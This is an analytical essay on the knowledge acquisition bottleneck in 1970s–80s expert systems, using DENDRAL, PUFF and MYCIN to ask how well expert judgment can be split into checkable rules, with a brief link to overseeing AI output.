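# The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck in Expert Systems and What It Predicts for Decomposing Expert Judgment

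## What expert systems were and what the knowledge acquisition bottleneck named

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions in a specialist field, such as infectious disease or organic chemistry, from an explicit store of knowledge. Its builders take that knowledge from experts or their records. Work on the earliest expert system, DENDRAL, began at Stanford University in 1965. In the 1980s, a commercial industry grew around these programs and then shrank. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the claim that obtaining and encoding expert knowledge, more than reasoning with it, limits what expert systems can do.

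The claim is relevant today because people who oversee AI systems increasingly face output, such as a long medical answer, that they cannot easily judge as a whole. Some hope to split an expert's judgment into smaller questions that someone can check. Builders of expert systems tried something close to that for two decades and published a good deal about how it went.

### Rules and the engine that applies them

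MYCIN, a Stanford program that used separate rules to give expert-level advice on infections, is the usual example for explaining the parts of an expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) divides it into a store of knowledge and an inference engine. The store is mostly a set of rules of the form "if A and B are true, then there is evidence that C is true". The inference engine is a general program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. It contains no medical knowledge, so someone can replace the infection rules with rules about another subject and keep the engine.

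A toy rule base for a garage might hold two rules:

- Rule 1: IF the starter will not turn AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.
- Rule 2: IF the battery is flat AND the battery is less than three years old, THEN recharge the battery.

MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for facts that establish it. Suppose the goal is to decide whether to recharge the battery. The engine searches for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 2. Rule 2 requires a flat battery, and nobody has entered that fact, so "the battery is flat" becomes a new goal. Rule 1 has that conclusion, and its conditions concern the starter and the headlights. No rule concludes anything about either, so the program asks the user about both. If both answers are yes, the engine records a flat battery, returns to Rule 2, asks the battery's age and, if it is under three years,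 recommends recharging. In forward chaining, the user enters the facts first and the engine draws whatever conclusions follow from the same rules. Backward chaining instead produces a consultation, in which the program asks each question because a rule needs the answer.

Ordinary software also contains expertise. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that a payroll program embodies knowledge of accounting and tax, and they concede that the line between explicit and implicit knowledge is imprecise. The difference still matters in practice, because an accountant can read, dispute and replace an explicit rule but would struggle to find the tax law in a few thousand lines of conventional code.

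A knowledge engineer draws knowledge out of an expert and writes it in a form the program can use. Elicitation covers all the procedures for doing so: interviewing experts, having them think aloud, and having them correct a program's errors. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the job title to 1968. Donald Michie, a fellow AI researcher, had called the work on DENDRAL "epistemological engineering", and Feigenbaum wanted a name that was easier to pronounce. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the engineer's routine was to interview the expert, draft candidate rules, run them on test cases, trace the chain of rules behind each mistake, and ask the expert what to change.

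### Feigenbaum's position in 1977

Edward Feigenbaum led the Stanford group behind DENDRAL, MYCIN and several other programs. In a 1977 paper, he argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only "very secondarily" from the generality of its inference method. He based this partly on an analogy with people. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist, so human skill seems to come more from the specialty than from a general ability to reason.

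DENDRAL supplied better evidence. The program listed the structures a molecule might have, using readings from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures them. Feigenbaum reports that it rivalled expert chemists only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had given it specialist knowledge. Within those families, it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts. On one problem, the mass spectrometry rules alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the group added nuclear magnetic resonance measurements and a simple theory for interpreting them, only the correct structure remained.

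That last result is slightly confounded, because the second instrument added new data as well as new knowledge. DENDRAL also had one general component that people could not match, an algorithm for enumerating every structure that satisfies a given set of constraints. The program therefore supports a narrower claim than Feigenbaum's, that specialist knowledge makes most of the difference when the work consists of interpreting evidence. The field nevertheless adopted his broader claim. Allen Newell, who had built some of the best-known general problem-solvers, wrote in 1985 that expert systems were the major advance of the past decade, a remark quoted at the start of the Computer History Museum's *AAAI-17 Invited Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) history* (2017). King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still treats the need for extensive, structured knowledge of a field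 as DENDRAL's central lesson.

Feigenbaum's more consequential claim was about acquiring this knowledge. He wrote that much of what experts know is private because they are unable to state it, even when they are willing: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." This is usually called tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot readily put into words. As evidence, Feigenbaum pointed to apprenticeships, asking why else a doctorate or a medical internship would require years beside a master. This evidence is suggestive at best, because apprenticeships also give people practice and let a profession control who gets in.

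He thought a second party, or sometimes the expert, could still uncover the knowledge, or enough of it to run a program, through painstaking analysis of a large number of highly specific problems. People who cite him often leave this out and keep only his point that experts cannot recite their rules on request. His opening example was PUFF, a lung-test program whose rules came quickly. Decades later, in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Feigenbaum compared what his group had wanted from a doctor, the rules of good judgment packaged together, to a gold bar. He compared what a learning program works from, a hundred thousand labelled examples with no explanation attached, to gold dust.

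### Where the word "bottleneck" came from

In the 1977 paper, Feigenbaum uses the word "bottleneck" when explaining why the group built META-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules of mass spectrometry from recorded spectra. He says that the group was interested in how scientists form theories, and that acquiring domain knowledge had become "the bottleneck problem" in building application programs. META-DENDRAL was thus also a proposal for acquiring rules without relying on an expert to supply them. It reproduced rule sets that chemists had earlier supplied by hand, and for one group of complex ringed molecules it found rules that chemists had not fully worked out.

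The bottleneck was not yet a slogan when the paper appeared. The paper's closing list of problems facing knowledge engineers includes inadequate hardware, the difficulty of delivering systems to users, the lack of reusable software, too few trained engineers and uncertain funding, but not experts' trouble in saying what they know. By 1980, in *Knowledge Engineering: The Applied Side of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum had gone further and called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck for artificial intelligence generally.

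"Bottleneck" covers two different complaints. One is that experts cannot say what they know. The other is that getting their knowledge out of them and into code takes too long and costs too much. More staff and better tools would reduce the delay and expense but might do little to help experts say what they know.

### The industry: forecasts and results

The commercial boom followed within a few years. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reports that Teknowledge, one of two companies that spun off from Feigenbaum's Stanford project in 1981, expected sales of $3 million to $6 million in 1983. More than 7,500 people attended the main international AI conference in 1985. Estimates of investment that year, as distinct from revenue, run to about $1 billion, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026).

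Gaines reprints a 1985 projection in which the market for expert systems grows from 74 that year to 810 in 1990, and the whole AI market grows from 719 to 4,245. The table gives no unit, but the figures are evidently in millions of dollars.

*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), the annual review of a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, is one of the better sources on results. It compares the newsletter's earlier projections with its later estimates of what had happened. The editor, Paul Harmon, calls the method "less than scientific" and says past figures were usually too high.

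| US sales of tools for building expert systems | 1988, estimated | 1989, forecast | 1989, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized tools for PCs and workstations | 3,500 units, $23.5 million | 7,000 units | 4,500 units, $30 million |
| Mainframe tools | 175 units, $11 million | 400 units, $25 million | 237 units, $22 million |

Sales grew and mainframe revenue doubled, but unit sales fell well short of a forecast made only a year earlier. The two rows add up to about $52 million for 1989, compared with the $570 million projected in 1985 for expert systems that year. The comparison is rough because the $52 million leaves out hardware, consulting and the cheapest PC tools. It is consistent with Gill (1995), who writes in *Early Expert-Systems* that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

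Several tool vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988, while the companies using the tools grew steadily more confident. Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred working systems of medium to large size and several thousand smaller ones. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use. Both counts favour successful systems, since few people write up a system that nobody uses. But Gill's telephone survey of systems from a 1987 catalogue found that most had fallen into disuse or been dropped by 1992, and about a third were thriving.

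Senator thinks the knowledge acquisition bottleneck had a lot to do with the vendors' failure. The vendors sold shells, which were inference engines with empty rule bases. Customers had to fill the rule bases themselves, and this was the major cost of an expert system. According to Communications of the ACM, companies that bought software to automate expertise also found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. But the vendors had other problems at the same time. Cheap general-purpose workstations overtook the specialised machines on which much of the software ran. Corporate customers wanted tools that ran on their mainframes, and many vendors had none. Senator also observes that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a perfect diagnostic program would have saved little time.

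Some of the technology also survived under other names, chiefly as "business rules" in database software. Gaines cites a system at an Eli Lilly fermentation plant that took over 40 hours a month of monitoring from one specialist and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its result was uncertain. The industry's decline is therefore weak evidence about expert judgment, and the argument has to be based on the rules and test results of individual systems.

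### A rule base as a decomposition of judgment

Decomposition means replacing one judgment with several smaller ones and a method for combining them. A rule base replaces "What should we do about this car?" with a handful of questions about starters, headlights and battery age, and the inference engine combines the answers. The mechanic can read Rule 1 and say whether it is true, and a driver who knows nothing about cars can look at the headlights. Looking at the headlights is a checkable subtask, a part of a larger judgment whose result someone can verify without making the whole judgment.

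Feigenbaum's group designed each rule to capture a "chunk" of knowledge that was meaningful to the specialist on its own, small enough to understand and large enough to be worth stating. But Feigenbaum warned that writing knowledge as rules cannot make it modular if the field itself is not. Rules may still help people discover what separate parts exist.

The question here is whether expert judgment can be split into subtasks that overseers of AI systems can check. Some overseers already grade a model's answers against a list of separate criteria that experts have written. Factored cognition, the proposal to solve hard problems by splitting them into small and mostly independent tasks, takes this idea further. The knowledge engineers split up judgment so that a machine could make it, whereas an overseer splits it up to check work that a machine has already done. Checking a judgment may need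 fewer parts than making it, but may also need the parts that experts find hardest to state.

A decomposition can fail at four points, and each of them gives a question to put to every case. The garage shows all four.

Articulation fails when the expert cannot state the parts. A mechanic hears the starter click and knows the battery is fine, but cannot say what in the sound told her, so nobody writes the rule. Coverage fails when the parts miss cases, such as a corroded terminal, which can also stop the starter and dim the lights. The two rules will then recommend a recharge with no sign that anything is wrong. Brittleness is the term in the literature for this abrupt, unnoticed failure outside the cases a system's builders had in mind.

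Combination fails when the parts are correct but the result of combining them is wrong. For example, a third rule might treat slow windscreen wipers as evidence of a flat battery. This rule and Rule 1 are both true, but dim lights and slow wipers come from the same low voltage. An inference engine that counts them as independent evidence will assign too much confidence to the diagnosis, and no one reading the rules one at a time would catch the error.

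Maintenance fails when keeping the rules correct takes too much work. If a carmaker switches to lamps that hold their brightness as the voltage drops, Rule 1 stops working on the new models, even though nobody has changed it. Someone has to notice, rewrite the rule, and then look for every other rule that relied on its conclusion.

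## PUFF: lung-test rules that came quickly

Feigenbaum opened his 1977 paper with PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. It was one of the easiest expert systems to build, and its builders said openly why they chose the problem.

A patient with suspected lung disease breathes through a tube in the hospital's lung laboratory while an instrument records how much air moves and how fast. A pulmonary physiologist then dictates a short report on whether the lungs are normal, whether any disease is obstructive (air leaves too slowly) or restrictive (the lungs hold too little), how severe it is, and which disease is likely. PUFF wrote this report from the measurements and a few facts about the patient, such as age, sex and smoking history.

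### Building the rules

Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) report in *PUFF* that the hospital's physiologists had already thought about writing a program to interpret lung tests. The physiologists had struggled to turn their criteria into an algorithm, and found it easier to state them as separate if-then rules. The Stanford engineers supplied an inference engine by removing the rules about infections from MYCIN.

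The team chose 100 past cases that covered the range of lung diseases. As the expert explained how to interpret the cases, the engineers wrote rules, added them to the program and ran more cases. Feigenbaum reports that this produced 55 rules in under 50 hours with the expert and under 20 person-weeks of engineering. On average, each rule took less than an hour of the expert's time and, assuming a 40-hour week, less than 15 hours of engineering. The team could not have copied the rules from a medical textbook, because none contained them at the time.

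The errors appeared when the program ran. The expert was sometimes surprised or frustrated by gaps and inconsistencies, and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules. To judge a rule on paper, an expert has to imagine every patient it might apply to and every other rule that might apply at the same time, whereas judging a diagnosis only requires looking at one patient's results, which is a familiar task. An expert's approval of each rule was therefore weak evidence that the rules would work together, so the team had to test them on real cases.

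In some fields, the corrections may never end. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Feigenbaum in *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describing experts who accept a rule but add that it stops being true once you have seen enough patients. At that point, he says, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases."

The famous 50 hours produced a first version of PUFF. Corrections slowed enough to satisfy the expert, but the rule base kept growing. By 1983, the hospital version had 400 rules, compared with 64 in the research version. The number of measurements and other quantities that the rules referred to rose only from 59 to 75, which suggests that most of the new rules drew finer distinctions among facts the program already had.

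### Rule 31, clause by clause

Rule 31 identifies emphysema, a disease that destroys the lungs' air sacs. It applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The patient has obstructive airways disease of at least mild severity.
2. The patient has at least a mild diffusion defect, meaning that gas passes between the lungs and the blood less easily than it should.
3. Total lung capacity, the air in the lungs after a full breath in, is at least 110% of the predicted value.
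4. The share of this air that stays in the lungs after a full breath out is at least 10 percentage points above the predicted share.

A technician could check the third and fourth conditions with simple arithmetic on the laboratory's printout. The first is a conclusion that has to come from other rules beforehand. The second depends on where someone draws the line between a normal result and a mild defect.

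If all four conditions hold, the rule concludes that the obstructive disease is emphysema, with a certainty factor of 0.9. Certainty factors, which come from MYCIN, range from -1 to 1 and measure how strongly evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. The rule also adds a sentence to the report, with a certainty of 1.0, listing the four findings and stating that together they indicate emphysema.

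Feigenbaum prints the report for a patient who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 48 years. Total lung capacity was 127% of the predicted value, the share of trapped air was 21 points too high, and gas transfer was 48% of predicted. PUFF estimated the severity of the obstruction in three ways. Two supported "moderately severe", each with a certainty of 0.7, and the third supported "severe" with a certainty of 0.9. MYCIN's formula for combining evidence turns two 0.7s into 0.91, so PUFF chose "moderately severe" over "severe" by 0.01.

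All three measures describe how air leaves the same lungs in the same breathing test, so they are far from independent. The dim headlights and slow wipers in the garage example had the same problem. It did little harm here because the two answers were next to each other on the scale.

Rule 31 then applied, and its sentence about emphysema appeared in the report. The next sentence was nearly identical but left out total lung capacity, and it evidently came from an overlapping rule. The patient's productive cough also counted as evidence of bronchitis, so the final diagnosis was a mixture of the two diseases.

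### How well PUFF agreed with physicians

Feigenbaum's group tested the rules on 150 cases that it had not used to build them. The group compared PUFF's interpretation of each case with the expert's and scored agreement, first requiring the same degree of severity and then allowing a difference of one degree. Agreement ranged from about 90% to about 100%, depending on the disease and the scoring.

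Aikins and colleagues published a fuller evaluation. The team revised the rules on 107 cases until the expert was satisfied, froze the program, and ran it on 144 new cases. The numbers are so close to Feigenbaum's that this may be the same test, reported more exactly. The fuller evaluation also included a physician from another medical center who had played no part in building PUFF. The physician and the expert read all 144 cases separately. In the percentages below, two readings agree if they differ by at most one degree of severity.

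| Diagnosis | Expert and outside physician | Expert and PUFF | Outside physician and PUFF | Number of diagnoses by expert / outside physician / PUFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 95% | 92% | 31 / 26 / 30 |
| Obstructive disease | 94% | 99% | 94% | 79 / 85 / 89 |
| Restrictive disease | 92% | 99% | 85% | 52 / 45 / 55 |
| Diffusion defect | 90% | 91% | 85% | 53 / 35 / 52 |
| Average | 92% | 96% | 89% | |

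PUFF agreed with the outside physician almost as often as the expert did, which is a good result for a small program. But the scoring was generous, because on the paper's scale of mild (1), moderate (2) and severe (3), anyone who called every diseased patient "moderate" would never be more than one degree off.

The last column also raises a doubt about the 99% for obstructive disease. PUFF diagnosed it in 89 patients and the expert in 79, so they must have disagreed about whether at least 10 of the 144 patients (7%) had it. Aikins and colleagues say they did not treat "normal" and "mild" as close. Perhaps they applied this rule only to patients with no disease at all, so that a missed mild obstruction still counted as agreement if the patient had something else. Or perhaps the two sets of figures count patients differently. Either way, the 99% does not mean that PUFF and the expert nearly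 always agreed on who had obstructive disease.

Neither test could show that PUFF was right about the patients' lungs, because the standard was a physician's reading of the same numbers. Nobody compared the diagnoses with tissue samples or with what later happened to the patients. The expert found 53 diffusion defects and PUFF found 52, while the outside physician found only 35. PUFF's rules evidently matched its own expert's threshold for diagnosing a defect. If that threshold was too low, PUFF would have repeated the expert's mistakes and still scored well. Agreement with the expert is nonetheless a reasonable test for a program that saves the expert from dictating reports.

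### Use in the hospital

The hospital's staff used PUFF every day. Kunz (2007), in *From PUFF to integrated concurrent engineering*, dates the daily use from 1977 and believes PUFF was the first AI application anyone used in practice. Aikins and colleagues give 1979, perhaps because they count from the version rewritten for the hospital's own computer. By the time of their paper, PUFF had interpreted more than 4,000 cases, at about ten patients a day.

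A physiologist checked every report and accepted about 85% without changes. This figure is weaker evidence than the comparison on 144 cases, because the physiologist had already seen PUFF's answer. In most of the other reports, the physiologist only added a remark comparing the results with an earlier visit. PUFF had no rules about earlier visits, a mild gap in coverage that the physiologist could easily notice and fix. The physiologist could also have written the whole report, so PUFF's record does not show that someone less qualified could have done the checking.

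Maintaining PUFF was harder than the quick start suggested. Aikins and colleagues found that changing one rule sometimes unexpectedly affected the behavior of others. The hospital and research versions were in different programming languages, and engineers sometimes had difficulty making the same change in both.

PUFF's knowledge nevertheless lasted longer than the original program. *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, a directory from the 1990s, lists PUFF as still working at the hospital and reports sales of several hundred copies of a commercial successor, Pulmonary Consult. The entry's contact is Kunz, one of PUFF's builders. A related patent, *Pulmonary diagnostic system* (Fallat, Hsu and colleagues, 1989), puts the severity labels and the numerical cut-offs between them in a separate configuration file. A laboratory that disagreed about where "mild" begins could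 presumably change that number and keep the rest.

### Why this problem was easy

Nearly everything PUFF needed was already a number in the laboratory's computer. Physicians see the curve on a graph of air flow against volume as a shape, but the program could use a slope calculated from two points on the curve instead. There were only a few broad diagnoses, and the laboratory's files held plenty of past cases, any of which the expert could diagnose from the same measurements PUFF used. Physiologists tended to phrase their reports the same way from one patient to the next, so the program could assemble its reports from stock sentences.

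The builders knew most of this in advance. Aikins and colleagues list seven reasons for choosing lung tests, including that the task required little knowledge and that accurate diagnosis didn't depend on another large body of medical knowledge. MYCIN's advice had often suffered because patients had related diseases that the program didn't cover. The AI researchers also wanted a system in clinical use to make their methods more credible. PUFF would not require professionals to spend a lot of time typing in data, as earlier programs had.

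Builders later turned such considerations into general advice. In *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, Hayes-Roth, who worked at the Stanford spin-off Teknowledge, gives guidelines that many American projects followed. He recommends problems that an expert can solve over the telephone in three minutes to three hours, and advises against problems where experts disagree about whether a solution is correct. He also rules out problems where builders can't get started with only a limited part of the expert's knowledge.

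The telephone test helps avoid problems that experts would have trouble articulating. If an expert can solve a problem over the phone, someone else can put all the relevant facts into words or numbers, and the expert does not need to see or touch anything. Lung tests easily meet this condition. The time limit keeps the problem small, though Hayes-Roth still thought that expert competence in a narrow area took 500 to 1,000 rules. He thought 50 rules were enough for an interesting demonstration and occasionally for a useful product, and PUFF began as both. The condition that experts agree held only partly, as the 53 and 35 diffusion defects show. PUFF's builders avoided this disagreement by taking their rules from one expert.

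### What choosing easy problems does to the record

It is reasonable to choose problems that a method can solve, but if builders mostly attempt problems like PUFF's, their success rate will not show how much expert judgment can be broken into rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, long-standing critics of AI, thought the field had succeeded only by retreating to areas cut off from everyday common sense. PUFF fits that description. They also claimed that programs could not rival the experts who supplied their rules. PUFF is evidence against that claim, at least for reading test results, because it agreed with its expert more often than a second physician did on the same 144 cases.

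The directory of clinical systems shows a similar pattern, with thirteen entries for laboratory systems and six for acute care, where the facts are less tidy and staff have less time to enter them. One of the six, ACORN, advised on emergency patients with chest pain at a London hospital until 1990. Its users claimed to consult it in 77% of suitable cases, but patient records contained clear evidence of this in only 23%. Builders' and users' reports of routine use can therefore greatly overstate how often people use a program.

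The advice about choosing problems is also biased, because Bobrow and colleagues based their guidelines on three projects that they considered successful. One of these, Pride, helped Xerox engineers design the mechanisms that move paper through copiers. It had done well in tests but was not yet in operational use. Without failed projects for comparison, nobody can tell whether a feature that the successes share, such as an enthusiastic expert, was less common among the failures.

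Hayes-Roth's rule about disagreement has the most serious consequences for anyone who wants to check an AI system's work in pieces, because it excludes problems on which experts disagree, and these are often where an overseer most needs help. PUFF's builders could correct a bad rule because the expert could tell from a patient's numbers what the diagnosis should have been. When no one can confidently give the right answer, it is much harder to notice that rules everyone has accepted have led to a wrong conclusion.

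## MYCIN: expert-level advice from separate rules

Specialists in infectious disease often disagree about which antibiotic to give, so MYCIN's builders were taking on the kind of problem that Hayes-Roth advises against. A physician with a dangerously ill patient may have to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the organism. The builders wanted MYCIN to advise on whether to treat the patient, which organisms to treat for, and which drugs to use at what dose. The program first covered blood infections and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

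### Rules from difficult patients

MYCIN's first experts were two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, it was "totally useless" to ask them for everything they knew, because they had no practice dissecting their own reasoning. The engineers got further by discussing specific difficult cases and pressing the physicians to justify each question and decision. They wrote the justifications down as rules, which the physicians could easily read and criticise. An earlier attempt to represent the same knowledge as a network of labelled links had stalled on a page or two of a medical textbook.

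The rule base grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a typical rule with three conditions:

1. The organism is gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard laboratory dye.
2. The organism is rod-shaped.
3. The organism grows in the presence of oxygen.

If all three hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty factor of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A technician can check the first two conditions with a microscope, without forming an opinion about the patient. The 0.8 is much harder to check. A few of MYCIN's certainty factors came from published statistics, but most were an expert's estimate. The rule also omits the reasons it is true, a gap that *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* examines.

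MYCIN's builders wanted people to be able to change one rule without changing the others. The order of the rules didn't affect the advice, so a physician could add a rule without deciding where to put it.

Choosing the drugs did not fit this scheme. The group first wrote that step as ordinary code, and later settled on having an algorithm propose treatments, which rules then evaluated. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the group's 1984 book on MYCIN, classes drug selection as a constraint satisfaction problem, where the choices must jointly meet a set of conditions. A drug that covers three likely organisms is less useful if another drug on the list already covers them, so the drugs cannot be chosen one at a time.

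### TEIRESIAS and the search for a faulty rule

Randall Davis, a doctoral student in the Stanford group, wrote TEIRESIAS so that a physician could correct MYCIN's rules with little help from an engineer. If MYCIN concludes that an organism is probably present and the physician disagrees, TEIRESIAS displays the rule behind the conclusion for the physician to accept or reject. If the physician accepts the rule, the error must be in one of its conditions, so TEIRESIAS displays the rule that established that condition. The search continues until it reaches a rule the physician rejects or a fact that someone entered incorrectly.

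If MYCIN has missed an organism, TEIRESIAS lists the rules that could have identified it and shows which condition kept each one from applying. A physician who agrees that none of them should have applied can conclude that a rule is missing and type a new one in English. TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule with a summary of the existing rules on the same subject. If most of those include a condition about how the organism entered the body, for instance, and the new rule doesn't, TEIRESIAS suggests adding it. It then reruns the case to see whether the advice has changed.

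This makes knowledge much easier to articulate, because the physician only has to recognise a bad step in a particular case. But the search starts from a conclusion the physician already knows is wrong, so TEIRESIAS is of little use to someone who cannot judge the conclusion.

It also works best when one rule is at fault. If each rule is reasonable and the error comes from how their evidence adds up, the physician can still change a rule until this patient's advice looks right, but the change will affect other patients too. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, warns that new knowledge can spoil advice on cases a program used to handle well, and recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after each change. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had run into this problem by 1976. In an email reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*,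 he told a colleague that adding a rule was easy but justifying and analysing it was not, especially once the system started recommending incorrect therapy.

### The blinded test on meningitis

Shortliffe carried out the first formal evaluation of MYCIN for his 1974 dissertation. Five Stanford specialists read records of its consultations on blood infections and judged each step separately: whether the patient needed treatment, which organisms mattered, what those organisms were, and which drugs to give. They also judged the overall advice. The specialists complained that they could not get a feel for the patients from MYCIN's questions and the answers, and they wondered how the program could. The questions evidently left out information that specialists expect to have, even if they might not need it.

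The overall approval rating was just under 75%. A second evaluation by ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, also gave about 75%. Both groups knew they were judging a computer, and some evaluators seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. Nobody knew whether 75% was a poor score, because nobody had graded physicians in the same way.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) fixed both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The selection had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case, and one to three viral cases. The researchers summarized each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without modifying the program.

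Eight people at Stanford prescribed from the same summaries: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. MYCIN's advice and the treatment the county hospital had actually given brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

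| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases with approval from at least five judges, out of 10 | Cases where the prescription missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
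| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, in large part because of the low ratings for the resident and the student. The study supports the claim that MYCIN did about as well as Stanford's specialists, but it is too small to show that MYCIN did better.

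The last column provides a standard independent of expert opinion, which PUFF's test lacked. The laboratory eventually identified the organisms, and MYCIN's drugs would have worked against them in all ten cases. However, this standard is easy to meet by prescribing too much. The county hospital's physicians also covered the organisms in every case, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. MYCIN was more selective. In all three cases where its advice lacked majority approval from the judges, it had recommended penicillin alone, and many of the judges wanted a combination or other drugs.

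### How far the judges disagreed

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that 53 of the 100 prescriptions had no two-thirds majority either way, because between three and five of the eight judges approved. On average, two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59% of the time. The judges approved in 428 of their 800 ratings, or 53.5%. Two people approving at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the specialists' agreement was only about nine percentage points better than chance.

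Letsinger looked for a pattern in the disagreement. Differences in leniency between judges explained almost none of it. Letsinger found only slight signs of rival schools of thought, and a few odd cases didn't account for the disagreement either. Some of it came from carelessness or confusion. In 37 of the 800 ratings, a judge rejected a treatment identical to his own or rated identical treatments differently. The judges may have been reacting to the doses, which the researchers had asked them to ignore.

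He also scored the judges against one another, using the cases where a judge's own choice matched one of the ten prescriptions. They averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. The comparison favours the judges, since they could look at the ten prescriptions before choosing their own.

MYCIN's builders originally wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. They later decided that this was probably unrealistic, because the specialists themselves could not reach it. Someone who asked a single judge about a prescription would have learned little about what another equally qualified judge would say, which is a reason not to rely on one expert's verdict when checking AI advice. The study did not test whether the specialists would have agreed more if they had judged the steps separately, as Shortliffe's first group had.

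### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described MYCIN as operational in a research setting and said it needed more evaluation before clinical use. The group intended to test it on hospital wards but never did. The group retired the infectious disease rules in 1978, a year before the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the meningitis study.

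*Major Lessons from This Work* attributes the decision to what the group had learned about putting a program into a clinic, and says the advice was excellent. PUFF got most of its data from a laboratory instrument, whereas MYCIN questioned a physician at a keyboard. A user who saw that a line of questions was leading nowhere could not interrupt to volunteer the fact that would end it. Physicians are also most likely to want advice when a patient is acutely ill, which is when they have the least time to type. Yu and colleagues listed the program's effect on patient care, its cost, its legal implications and its acceptance by physicians as unsettled.

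MYCIN's failure to reach the wards is weak evidence about whether its rules captured expert judgment, but it does mean that the rules were never tested by years of routine use. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN did well partly because the group kept adding knowledge from recent journals. In one case, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in new issues of specialty journals and not yet in the textbooks. Without such updates, the rules would have lost this advantage fairly soon.

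### How certainty factors combine

MYCIN handles uncertainty in two stages. In the first, it calculates the certainty of a single rule's conclusion by multiplying the certainty of the rule's weakest condition by the rule's own certainty factor. In Shortliffe's example, the organism is certainly gram-negative (1.0), is probably rod-shaped (0.8) and, less certainly, uses oxygen (0.6). The rule's factor is 0.8, so the conclusion's certainty is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition has a certainty of 0.2 or less, MYCIN treats it as unknown and does not apply the rule.

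When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

The formula can be read as each rule removing a share of the remaining doubt. A first factor of *x* leaves doubt of 1 − *x*, and the second rule removes a share *y* of it. The order makes no difference, and the total approaches 1 but never exceeds it. Weak evidence can bring the total close to 1 quickly, since ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each would combine to 0.89.

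The following two rules are simplified, and the calculation is an illustration, not a clinical one:

- Steroids rule: IF the patient takes steroids, THEN there is evidence (0.4) that *E. coli* is causing the infection.
- White-count rule: IF the patient's white blood cell count is low, THEN there is evidence (0.75) that *E. coli* is causing the infection.

For a patient who meets both conditions, the combined factor is 0.4 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85.

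Steroids can suppress the immune system, and a patient with a low white count has fewer cells to fight an infection. Both findings therefore suggest weakened immunity, which is a reason to take *E. coli* more seriously. If this is the only reason either finding matters, a physician who knows about the low white count has already allowed for weakened immunity, so the answer should stay near 0.75 after the physician learns about the steroids. The formula raises it to 0.85 because it counts weakened immunity twice.

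But if steroids also made *E. coli* more likely in some separate way, 0.85 might be about right. Neither rule contains the information needed to decide.

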